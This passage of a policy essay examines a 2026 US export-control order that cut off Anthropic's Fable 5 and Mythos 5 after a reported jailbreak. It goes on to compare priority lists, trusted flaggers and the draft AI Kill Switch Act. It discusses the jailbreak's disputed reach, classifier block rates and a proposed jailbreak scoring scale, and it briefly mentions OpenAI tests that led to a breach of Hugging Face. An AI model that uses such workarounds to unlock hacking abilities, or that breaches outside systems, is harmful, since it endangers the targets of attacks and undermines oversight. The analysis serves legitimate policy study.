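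Lawyers at first had to guess which power Lutnick had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* pointed to the department's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two different provisions in it:

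- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela;
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns particular countries, but the order treated a Canadian the same as a Russian, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The section of the Act that contains the second also provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had taken these steps before identifying the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip them. Their letter contains 12 questions about the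 order's authority and evidence (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. The rule clearly applies if an engineer in Boston gives secret designs to a French colleague. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code.

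Harvard Law Review doubts that this counts as a release. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology doesn't by itself reveal it. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

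*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written before the letter was public, found the legal framework at least plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. This would justify controlling those answers, but not harmless requests. To justify a complete block, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't keep the dangerous answers from foreign users. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law went that far.

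The department's authority over the weights therefore looks much stronger than its authority over ordinary use. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic says it cut off their access too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

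This is easy to believe, because a developer often sees only an operator's account, as with the clinic's chatbot described earlier. In such cases Anthropic couldn't tell whether the person typing was American. The same is true when an operator's agent sends requests automatically on behalf of thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to control this kind of indirect access as well as direct logins. Since the order took effect at once and a single foreign user could put Anthropic in breach, the company couldn't spend weeks collecting identity documents from customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) remarks that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's effects more visible, but Anthropic had few legal alternatives.

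The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could block model access for some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce could have avoided part of this by naming organisations that were allowed to keep access, as it did two weeks later for Mythos 5. That would have worked for a model with about 200 institutional customers, but not for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials could not have vetted them all individually.

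### How serious was the bypass?

The government's public case comes mainly from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, and from unnamed officials. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after it refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model.

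If that is true, the government had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic itself had said those abilities were too dangerous for general release, and an attacker could have used them against a bank or a power grid before the company finished a new filter.

Anthropic, however, says that the technique got Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known software flaws, and that this gave users nothing unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic left this out of its 12 June statement and disclosed it on 30 June, when it added that every model it had tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

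The company made these comparisons itself, and they cover only the examples in Amazon's report. They suggest that those examples would have given an attacker little that was new. The two sides disagree about whether the same technique could also unlock more dangerous abilities. Finding out would require testing it on a range of harder tasks.

The comparison with rival models also only partly supports Anthropic's case. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, stopping only Fable 5 gave the public little protection, but the government could equally conclude that it should restrict GPT-5.5 too. Jassy's concern about all frontier models lends some support to that conclusion. Anthropic's better argument is that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing new ones, because nobody knows how to prevent jailbreaks completely.

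Many outside experts agreed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and that officials should expect similar abilities in OpenAI's and Google's models. Seventy-six cybersecurity specialists, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse the order because it deprived defenders of their best tool, according to PixelMind AI's *Disarming the Defenders*. These experts are well placed to judge whether perfect safeguards are possible, but their general knowledge can't establish what this particular jailbreak allowed users to do.

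The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on 12 June. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic may have been willing to fix the flaw but not to take the model down in the meantime.

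### Objections to the procedure

Some critics, including Anthropic, accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model but objected to how it had done so. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported a statutory power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process, but said the order didn't meet that standard. It complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

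Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to create a proper framework. An executive order signed ten days earlier had set up only voluntary testing and, according to Axios, explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Developers therefore had no written rule to warn them that a jailbreak could lead to a shutdown. The House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the export order, who would decide, and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

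Singling out Anthropic also raised suspicions that the order was a punishment. Officials told reporters that it had nothing to do with the company's other disputes with the administration, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it on X as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. His post doesn't prove the suspicions right, but it shows why an official who has been feuding with a company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether its product is safe.

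### What customers lost

GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its programming assistant, three days after adding it. In its notice, GitHub apologised for the disruption and told customers that Opus 4.8 and other Claude models were still available, but gave no date for Fable 5's return.

Legion claimed a more serious loss. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and was building the model into products that draft and manage legal cases. It also employed developers in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quotes the company's allegation in its lawsuit that every day of the order disrupted its product and operations, though Legion had an interest in showing harm.

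Operators may also have lost the model without realising they depended on it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their sales platforms, customer workflows and coding tools for software that called Fable 5, including under another name or through a fallback setting. It cautioned that moving to Opus 4.8 might require new checks on data handling, validation and promises to customers. A compliance department can therefore take several days to approve a fallback that starts in seconds.

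Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the losses from the shutdown. Fable 5 had been available for just over three days, so few customers could have reorganised their work around it. Members of Glasswing may have lost more, because they were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. A flaw that went unnoticed for two weeks is a real loss, but nobody can estimate its size until someone exploits the flaw. Toner criticised the order for taking the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using it for cyber defence.

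### Who regained access first

The first customers to return were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. This figure comes from Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which first reported a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June. Axios and Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, confirmed its terms but not the number. Anthropic mentioned only a "small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

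The letter eased the controls on Mythos 5 but left those on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it came back first because the government could name its users. Lutnick removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

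| Who | What they regained | When |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 listed US institutions | Mythos 5 | Approved 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | Approved 26 June |
| Anthropic's direct customers worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Fable 5 | No date given on 30 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | No date given on 30 June |

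Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June. Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, so officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement had ended. European officials and other allies had already told Semafor that they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

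### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that the answers it doesn't block aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters more, because at a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also admits that the classifier interrupts more harmless programming work than before, but doesn't say how much more.

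The company made four commitments to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help them test both.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell officials about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
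- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how much of this the government demanded. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. But Anthropic describes them as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, and Lutnick's June letter mentioned only a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases". Still, the promises were voluntary only in a limited sense, since Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove points out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

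Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had thus, in practice, approved a model's release, weeks after an executive order meant to avoid licensing.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first two measures by Anthropic's account and high on both by the officials' account. A shared scale would clarify what they disagreed about, but someone independent would still have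 to do the scoring.

### Evidence from a three-day-old model

The June order shows that a government can cut off everyone's access to a frontier model in less than five hours. This was possible because Anthropic had not published the weights and because it obeyed an order it considered wrong. Neither condition would hold for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The case is much weaker evidence of how a forced withdrawal would affect a hospital or power company that had relied on a model for years, because Fable 5 was new and Opus 4.8 was still running. No one can tell whether the order prevented an attack, either. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, but three days is a short time to notice one.

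It is also hard to say how much the order achieved. Anthropic might have trained the same classifier without it, because Amazon had already told the company about the problem. Training took up to two and a half weeks, and the weakness would have stayed open during that time without a shutdown or a temporary restriction. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready. Anthropic already rerouted blocked requests this way, and most customers would have kept the model.

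The order probably influenced other developers. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a preview for government-approved partners. OpenAI had received no export order, but its competitor's two best models had just been suspended in an afternoon.

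## Operators and users with competing interests

Most of the people who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had done nothing wrong. The same will happen whenever someone restricts a model that many organisations share, because the danger may come through one operator while the restriction affects all of them. The operators will disagree about who should lose access, and each has a reason to give the decision-maker a biased account.

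### One danger and three operators

Suppose somebody uses a model to break into companies' computers, and the break-ins cost the victims $10 million a day. The developer can't tell which of three operators the requests come through, but puts the probability at 70% for operator A, 20% for B and 10% for C. Cutting off A would cost A and its users $1 million a day. Cutting off B, which runs a hospital service, would cost $6 million a day, and cutting off C would cost $0.5 million.

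If the attacker can't switch operators, the developer can judge each one separately. Cutting off an operator averts, on average, $10 million times the probability that the misuse comes through it, which is $7 million for A, $2 million for B and $1 million for C. The developer should therefore cut off A and C, because each cut averts more than it costs, and let the hospital keep its access. The net gain is $8 million minus $1.5 million, or $6.5 million a day.

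| Who loses access | Cost per day | Net gain if the misuse can't move | Net gain if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $6 million | −$1 million |
| B | $6 million | −$4 million | −$6 million |
| A and C | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| A and B | $7 million | $2 million | −$7 million |
| All three | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Cutting off A and C is certain to hurt at least one innocent operator, because the attacker uses only one. C has a 90% chance of being innocent, and on average innocent operators bear half of the $1.5 million. Even the operator the attacker uses may have done nothing worse than accept a bad customer.

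If the attacker can open an account with whichever operator remains, cutting off A and C costs $1.5 million a day and doesn't stop the attack. Cutting off all three does stop it, for a net gain of $2.5 million a day. In real cases, the attacker will usually have some chance of managing the move. If that chance is 50%, cutting off only A and C is also worth $2.5 million a day. The developer should leave the hospital connected if the chance is lower than 50%, and cut off all three if it is higher.

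After cutting off A and C, the developer can check whether the break-ins continue. If they do, they may have come through the hospital all along, in which case A and C should get their access back. But the attacker may instead have moved to the hospital after the cut, and then all three need to be cut off. The hospital's records of when the requests began could show which happened.

### What each party knows and wants

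The developer bases its figures of 70%, 20% and 10% on incomplete evidence. It may see unusual traffic in A's account but almost none of B's traffic, if the hospital keeps its data inside its own cloud environment, as Banner does. Part of the developer's suspicion of B would then come from having so little information about B.

An independent examiner could read B's logs. If the examiner found that the attacker was not using B, the attacker would have to be using A or C, and the net gain from cutting off both would rise to $8.5 million a day. If the examiner found that the attacker was using B, cutting off B alone would bring a net gain of $4 million a day. The examination therefore raises the expected net gain from $6.5 million to $7.6 million a day. The hospital might still refuse, because the logs contain patients' details. A would have less innocent reasons to refuse an examination if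 it suspected that one of its own customers was the attacker.

An operator and some of its users may want different responses when a model is flagged. For example, a firm might sell hospitals a tool that summarises patient records. If the underlying model starts leaving out allergies, many doctors would want to stop using the tool at once, but the firm may prefer to keep it running until there is a fix, because it loses revenue every day the tool is down. In another case, the firm may want to withdraw the tool at the first flag to avoid lawsuits, while a busy ward would rather keep it and check each summary by hand. The developer normally hears only the firm's side, because its contract is with the firm.

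Letting each hospital choose between the flagged model and an older one would suit more of these users than a single switch for the firm's whole account. This works only if the people who choose also control the risk. A ward can decide to check its summaries twice, but it can't accept the risk of a break-in on another company's behalf.

### Why operators overstate their losses

In the example, the developer has to ask each operator what it would lose if cut off. If the developer believes the answers, an operator can keep its access by claiming a loss greater than the damage that cutting it off would prevent. A would have to claim more than $7 million a day, seven times its real loss. C would only have to claim more than $1 million, which is twice its real loss and hard to disprove.

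An operator that exaggerates saves its own money at other people's expense. If A succeeds, it saves $1 million a day, and the victims of the break-ins bear an expected $7 million in losses that the developer could have prevented. Even the hospital, which would keep its access by telling the truth, has a reason to exaggerate, because it doesn't know how strongly the developer suspects it.

Operators can block the full cut by modestly exaggerating their losses. The cut is worthwhile only if those losses total less than $10 million, and the true total is $7.5 million. If all three operators overstate their losses by 40%, the reported total is $10.5 million, and the developer wrongly leaves everyone connected to an attacker who can move freely between them.

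Discounting every claim would penalize those who report honestly. If the developer divides all claims by four, an honest hospital's $6 million claim counts as $1.5 million, and the hospital loses a service it should have kept.

The developer could also charge operators for staying connected. Suppose the daily charge equals the expected damage, which is $7 million for A, $2 million for B and $1 million for C. A and C would rather lose access than pay, while B, the hospital, would rather pay. This is the right result, and no operator has to state its losses. However, the hospital would be paying $2 million a day for an attack that probably has nothing to do with it, and a poorer hospital might not have the money. The charges would also be wrong if the developer's probabilities were wrong.

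Settling the claims before an emergency is more practical, because someone has time to check them. Records from earlier interruptions would help, since an operator could use them to show what it lost. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when access stopped and which substitute model they used.

### Protected sites in a power cut

Grid companies face a similar problem when there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Britain's plan for a long shortage, the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), divides ordinary customers into 18 blocks of roughly equal demand, which lose power in turn for about three hours at a time. In a mild shortage, the rota picks up where the last one stopped, so the same blocks don't always lose power first. Protected sites stay connected as far as the grid allows.

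| Tier | Who qualifies | Examples | Who vouches for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Energy sites whose loss would harm the wider system | Power stations, gas terminals | The national system operator advises |
| 1 | Sites where a power cut would soon endanger lives | Hospitals with emergency departments | A government department |
| 2 | Sites whose loss would do serious, prolonged harm to public health, essential services or national security | Ambulance control rooms, waterworks, vital data centres | A government department |
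| 3 | Factories that run continuously and would suffer heavy damage or take over 12 hours to restart | Glass and steel works | An independent financial assessor |

The company that runs the local network keeps the list. A site that it turns down can ask the energy ministry to decide.

Several conditions make it harder for sites to claim protection they don't need. A tier 3 factory must show that repeated power cuts would cause repair costs of at least 10% of the value of its fixed assets, unless it qualifies on restart time. Applicants must explain why they can't install a standby generator, though energy sites and hospitals may be exempt. During a shortage, a protected site must reduce its consumption to what its critical function needs and keep records to prove it. The network company checks every two years whether each site still qualifies, and removes those that don't confirm their details.

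These conditions suggest that officials expected some applicants to exaggerate. They don't show how many do, or whether the checks catch them.

There is better evidence that a priority list can fail because there is no time to use it. In a proposal to change the grid's technical rules, NESO, the national system operator, said that when it had to disconnect between 20% and 40% of demand quickly, there wasn't time to use the code's blocks. Critical sites could lose power even where it was technically possible to spare them. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reports that the regulator approved a change allowing network companies to leave protected sites out of the second group of customers they disconnect. Until then, a hospital with a valid place on the list could still have lost power in a fast emergency. An AI priority list would have the same flaw if an automatic cut-out acted before anyone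 consulted it.

### Restoring telephone lines

The American Telecommunications Service Priority system sets the order in which phone companies install and repair lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, writes the rules, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manages the system. It is always in effect, so nobody has to declare an emergency first (CISA, 2024). According to the FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022), more than 2,000 organisations had enrolled about 365,000 active circuits.

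| Category | Examples | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A new line for officials responding to a declared disaster | E |
| National security leadership | Presidential communications | 1 |
| National security posture and attack warning | Intelligence, military command | 2 to 5 |
| Public health, safety, and law and order | Hospitals, police, air traffic control | 3 to 5 |
| Public welfare and the economy | Food distribution, the banking system | 4 or 5 |

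Level E applies only to installing new lines and lapses after 30 days unless officials extend it. The Department of Homeland Security assigns the levels. A hospital or state government needs a federal agency to sponsor its request, and can apply directly only if it shows that it tried and failed to find a sponsor. Users have to justify their priority again at least every three years. They may have to pay set-up and monthly fees, which discourage frivolous claims but also put off small clinics.

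If no spare line is available, a phone company may take one from a customer without asking. It takes lines without priority first, then those with the lowest priority, but must leave a reasonable number for the public. It must try to tell the customer why it took the line and for how long. The rules also protect the company, because a carrier that favoured some customers on its own initiative could break the law against unreasonable preference. An AI developer that kept one operator connected while cutting off its competitor might want similar protection.

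The FCC's account shows how such a list can fall behind the technology. The commission adopted the rules in 1988 and did not substantively change them until 2022. By then, many phone companies were replacing their old networks with internet-based ones, and government auditors had warned that the new networks might not support priority calls. Even the revised rules require companies to offer priority only on traditional voice lines. Offering it for data, video and internet calls is optional. The FCC's account has no count of users who exaggerated their needs.

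### What a list for AI services would need

A list of protected AI operators can copy much of this, but exemptions could let misuse continue, whereas exempting a hospital from a power cut shifts the shortage to someone else without making it worse. If a hospital keeps its access to a misused model, the attacker may move to the hospital's account. Protected accounts would be the most valuable to steal, so protected operators would need stricter identity checks than others.

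A list should also apply only when the danger comes from how someone uses the model. If the model itself starts recommending wrong doses, the hospital should be the first to lose access.

The list should cover functions instead of whole organisations. The American system gives priority to particular lines, and protected sites under the British system are expected to switch off whatever they can spare. A hospital might keep the software that sorts urgent messages but lose the assistant that drafts its newsletter.

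Protected functions need their own accounts. A British site normally qualifies for protection from planned power cuts only if it has its own circuit, or if few of its neighbours would stay connected along with it. Otherwise the network company tells it to pay for a separate circuit or a standby generator. Similarly, a hospital that shares a reseller's model account with 400 other businesses can't keep its access when they lose theirs unless the reseller has already separated its traffic.

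Someone other than the developer should assign the places, since a developer would be tempted to favour its largest customers. A health department could judge medical need, and a technical agency could check the accounts. In the United States, CISA would be an obvious candidate because it already manages the telephone list and its director would carry out the shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act. Each change of AI model should prompt a new check, since an operator may change models several times in two or three years and a check at that interval would be too slow.

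The list should also specify which operators regain service first. In June 2026 American officials drew up their list of organisations after the shutdown, when every operator already wanted to be on it. Operators needn't return exactly in order of need. Among telephone lines with the same priority, technicians start with whichever they can restore first, and a developer could likewise start with operators whose users it can verify quickly.

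The most important condition is a tested fallback. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could threaten a company's continuity unless a backup system can take over immediately. A contract clause doesn't show that the backup works, so the operator should test it. After finishing any legal and medical reviews the backup needs, the operator should switch to it for a full shift without telling staff in advance, then count the delays and errors.

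Two problems with a fallback won't show up when one operator tests it alone. The fallback may share the flagged model's weakness and have to go offline too. It may also lack capacity, because thousands of operators could switch to it within an hour. Developers and hosts would have to reserve computing power for protected functions, and someone would have to pay for it.

Suppose a working fallback reduces the hospital's loss in the earlier example from $6 million to $1.5 million a day. Cutting off all three operators then costs $3 million and brings a net gain of $7 million, whether or not the attacker can move. The net gain is $6.5 million from cutting off only A and C, and $2.5 million from cutting off all three without a fallback. With the fallback, the hospital would no longer need its place on the list, so a regulator could treat each place as temporary and require a plan for giving it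 up.

### Flags from rivals, investors and hosts

In the example, A would also keep its access if it persuaded the developer that the misuse had less than a 10% chance of coming through A. A could do this by reporting something suspicious about C. If C is also A's competitor, A has a second reason to do so.

The same problem arises between developers. A rival gains customers when a regulator suspends a popular model. A host can earn more if operators switch to its own models, but it also earns money from the flagged model and may prefer to keep quiet. Shareholders in the developer have a reason to stay silent, while short sellers have a reason to speak up. Amazon, whose finding preceded the June order, hosts Anthropic's models, has invested in the company and develops competing models, so it would have been hard to predict whether its interests would lead it to speak up or keep quiet.

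A flag can be accurate even when the person raising it has an interest in the outcome. Rivals and hosts often have the skill and access to find faults that others miss, so a rule that ignored their flags would lose good evidence. A better rule would require flaggers to declare what they own, sell and compete with, and to give enough detail for someone independent to repeat the finding. For example, if a rival reports a prompt that gets past a model's filters, a neutral tester can try it. A claim that another company's agents "seem deceptive" is much harder to check and deserves less weight when it comes from a competitor.

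A flag is more credible when the flagger stands to lose something by raising it. A host that reports a model it earns millions from probably believes what it says. When flaggers have nothing to lose, false flags soon outnumber correct ones and can overwhelm the system, as in the earlier example of 10,000 deployments.

### Trusted flaggers in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, national regulators award "trusted flagger" status to organisations that are good at finding illegal content, such as fraud or images of child abuse. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' notices. However, the platform alone decides whether to remove anything, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

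An applicant must show expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms, but it can have ties to those who gain from a removal. The Commission's list includes anti-piracy groups, an Estonian banking association and CropLife Lietuva, a Lithuanian pesticide industry group that flags illegal products. This can be reasonable for content, because a record company knows best which songs it owns. An equivalent rule for AI would also have to require independence from the flagged developer's competitors, or a rival could fund a flagger whose complaints would be read first.

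Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) explain in *There is literally zero funding* that regulators can suspend or revoke trusted flagger status if a flagger's notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must also warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time.

Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 allow a regulator to revoke the status only after an investigation in which the flagger can respond. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants regulators to give flaggers more time to explain a new problem than a recurring one. It also wants more consumer organisations to receive the status, so it has an interest in lenient rules.

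More than 70 organisations have trusted flagger status, but they send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Commission figures cited by Euroconsumers. Thirteen of the organisations are hotlines for illegal content. Better Internet for Kids, an EU online safety programme, counted 26,096 trusted flagger notices in its 2025 review of the hotlines.

One of them, the French association Point de Contact, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms and hosting services removed 97% of the content overall, but only 64% of intimate images shared without consent. The lower figure could mean that those notices were weaker or that the companies handled them badly, so removal rates are a poor measure of a flagger's accuracy. An AI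 regulator could use similar organisations to sort public complaints before they reach a developer.

Public data can't yet reliably show how often trusted flaggers are wrong, or how well the penalty works. In late 2025, Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers and showed them the Commission's database of platforms' decisions. One flagger had sent dozens of notices, but its representative thought that fewer than ten appeared there. Interviewees suspected that platforms had recorded some removals as breaches of their own terms rather than as illegal content.

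One organisation interviewed spent more than 200 working hours over six or seven months applying for the status. Flaggers receive no extra funding for the work, and another interviewee said that Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed only seven of the 46 organisations registered when they sent their invitations, and no platforms or regulators. Still, if flagging is unpaid and slow, an AI version might mainly attract organisations with a commercial reason to do it, such as rivals.

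The penalty would also need different wording for AI. Anyone can look at a post and form a view on whether it is illegal, but the signs of a dangerous AI system are usually ambiguous. At the error rates in the earlier example, more than 90% of flags from an honest and fairly accurate monitor would be wrong, so a rule that punished inaccuracy alone would soon stop it from flagging. The penalty should apply to flaggers who send no usable evidence, hide an interest or repeat a disproved claim.

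### Notice without a right to object

Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, the notice that operators and users receive must describe how an emergency order might affect them. But only the company under the order can petition the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider it, and it must do so within 48 hours. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

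An operator cannot object for itself under this procedure. The hospital in the example would receive a notice that it was about to lose $6 million a day, but could only ask the developer to object on its behalf. If the hospital pays the developer $5,000 a day, the developer has little financial reason to argue over that one account. The developer may also want to stay on good terms with the officials who will decide when its model can return. If the notice has to go through a cloud company, the 48 hours could run out before the hospital hears about the order.

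The hospital could try to sue under general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did in June 2026. The draft doesn't forbid this, but a court might decide that Congress meant to exclude everyone else by giving only the developer a right of review. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), ruling that consumers couldn't challenge milk price orders because the law gave the right of review to milk handlers.

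The older priority systems treat dependent organisations better, at least those that have applied for priority. A British site can dispute a refusal, and an American telephone user can appeal a priority decision to the Department of Homeland Security within 30 days, then to the FCC. A business that never applied has no such appeal when a phone company takes its line.

Congress could let operators petition for their own exemption without letting them challenge the whole order. An operator knows little about whether an incident justified a shutdown, but it knows its own losses, its users and the results of its last fallback test. To discourage exaggeration, the Secretary could require petitioners to have filed those figures before the incident.

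## When acting without consent is justified, and how it is reviewed

Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could object to an emergency order only after it took effect. Whether that is fair depends on why a government should be able to override the developer and how soon someone else would review the government's decision.

### The arguments for overriding consent

A developer that keeps a dangerous model running earns the revenue, while others bear much of the damage. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that the problem grows as AI moves from answering questions to taking action, "whether that be executing financial transactions or controlling transportation systems", quoted in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

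But a shutdown also hurts people who never agreed to it, such as the patients of a hospital that relies on the model. In the earlier example with three operators, cutting off the hospital cost $6 million a day and prevented an expected $2 million in damage. The harm to outsiders is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone, but whoever decides has to weigh the harm a shutdown would do to outsiders against the harm it would prevent.

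Another argument for acting without consent is that delay can allow irreversible harm, such as the theft of model weights or a death. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough. The June 2026 order is evidence against his view, since Anthropic had both models offline within five hours of receiving it. However, acting quickly makes mistakes more likely, and at the error rates in the earlier worked example, most flags are wrong. Urgency therefore justifies a brief, reversible restriction much more easily than a long shutdown.

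Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, said a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for more tests or safeguards before release. Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as one of the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking them. Amazon still found a weakness afterwards, so testing before release can't replace a power to act later.

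Finally, a company judges its own product when nobody outside it has the power to intervene. OpenAI's staff repaired a server in July 2026 and restarted the tests that led to the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic called the weakness in Fable 5 minor, which may have been correct but was also the most convenient conclusion for the company. Anthropic still supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

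The main objection to this argument is that officials usually know less about the model than its developer and have interests of their own. An AFP report in Japan Today collected reactions to the June order. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky said any startup building frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government". Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports Lieu's bill, warned against acting "impulsively" and against "political favoritism". David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen defended the order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused them of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely opposed regulation under President Biden.

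Thierer fears political misuse most of all. He calls a mandatory kill switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". In 2010 similar fears helped defeat a proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch". When that idea returned, Berin Szoka argued in TechFreedom's *Internet kill switch bill will return* that tightening the bill's definitions would not prevent abuse "without meaningful judicial review". His argument applies at least as well to the AI Kill Switch Act, because its definition of a loss-of-control scenario could cover trivial disobedience by an AI.

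Thierer also expects companies to do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety, and points out that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Both objections are stronger against everyday duties than against an emergency power that officials rarely use. But the June order stopped two leading American models while Chinese ones kept running, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that the administration had tripped up the American effort "from behind".

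Neither the company nor the official is a neutral judge. A reasonable compromise is to let the official act first and have someone independent review the decision soon afterwards. American courts accepted long ago that officials could act first.

### Rotten poultry and disability payments

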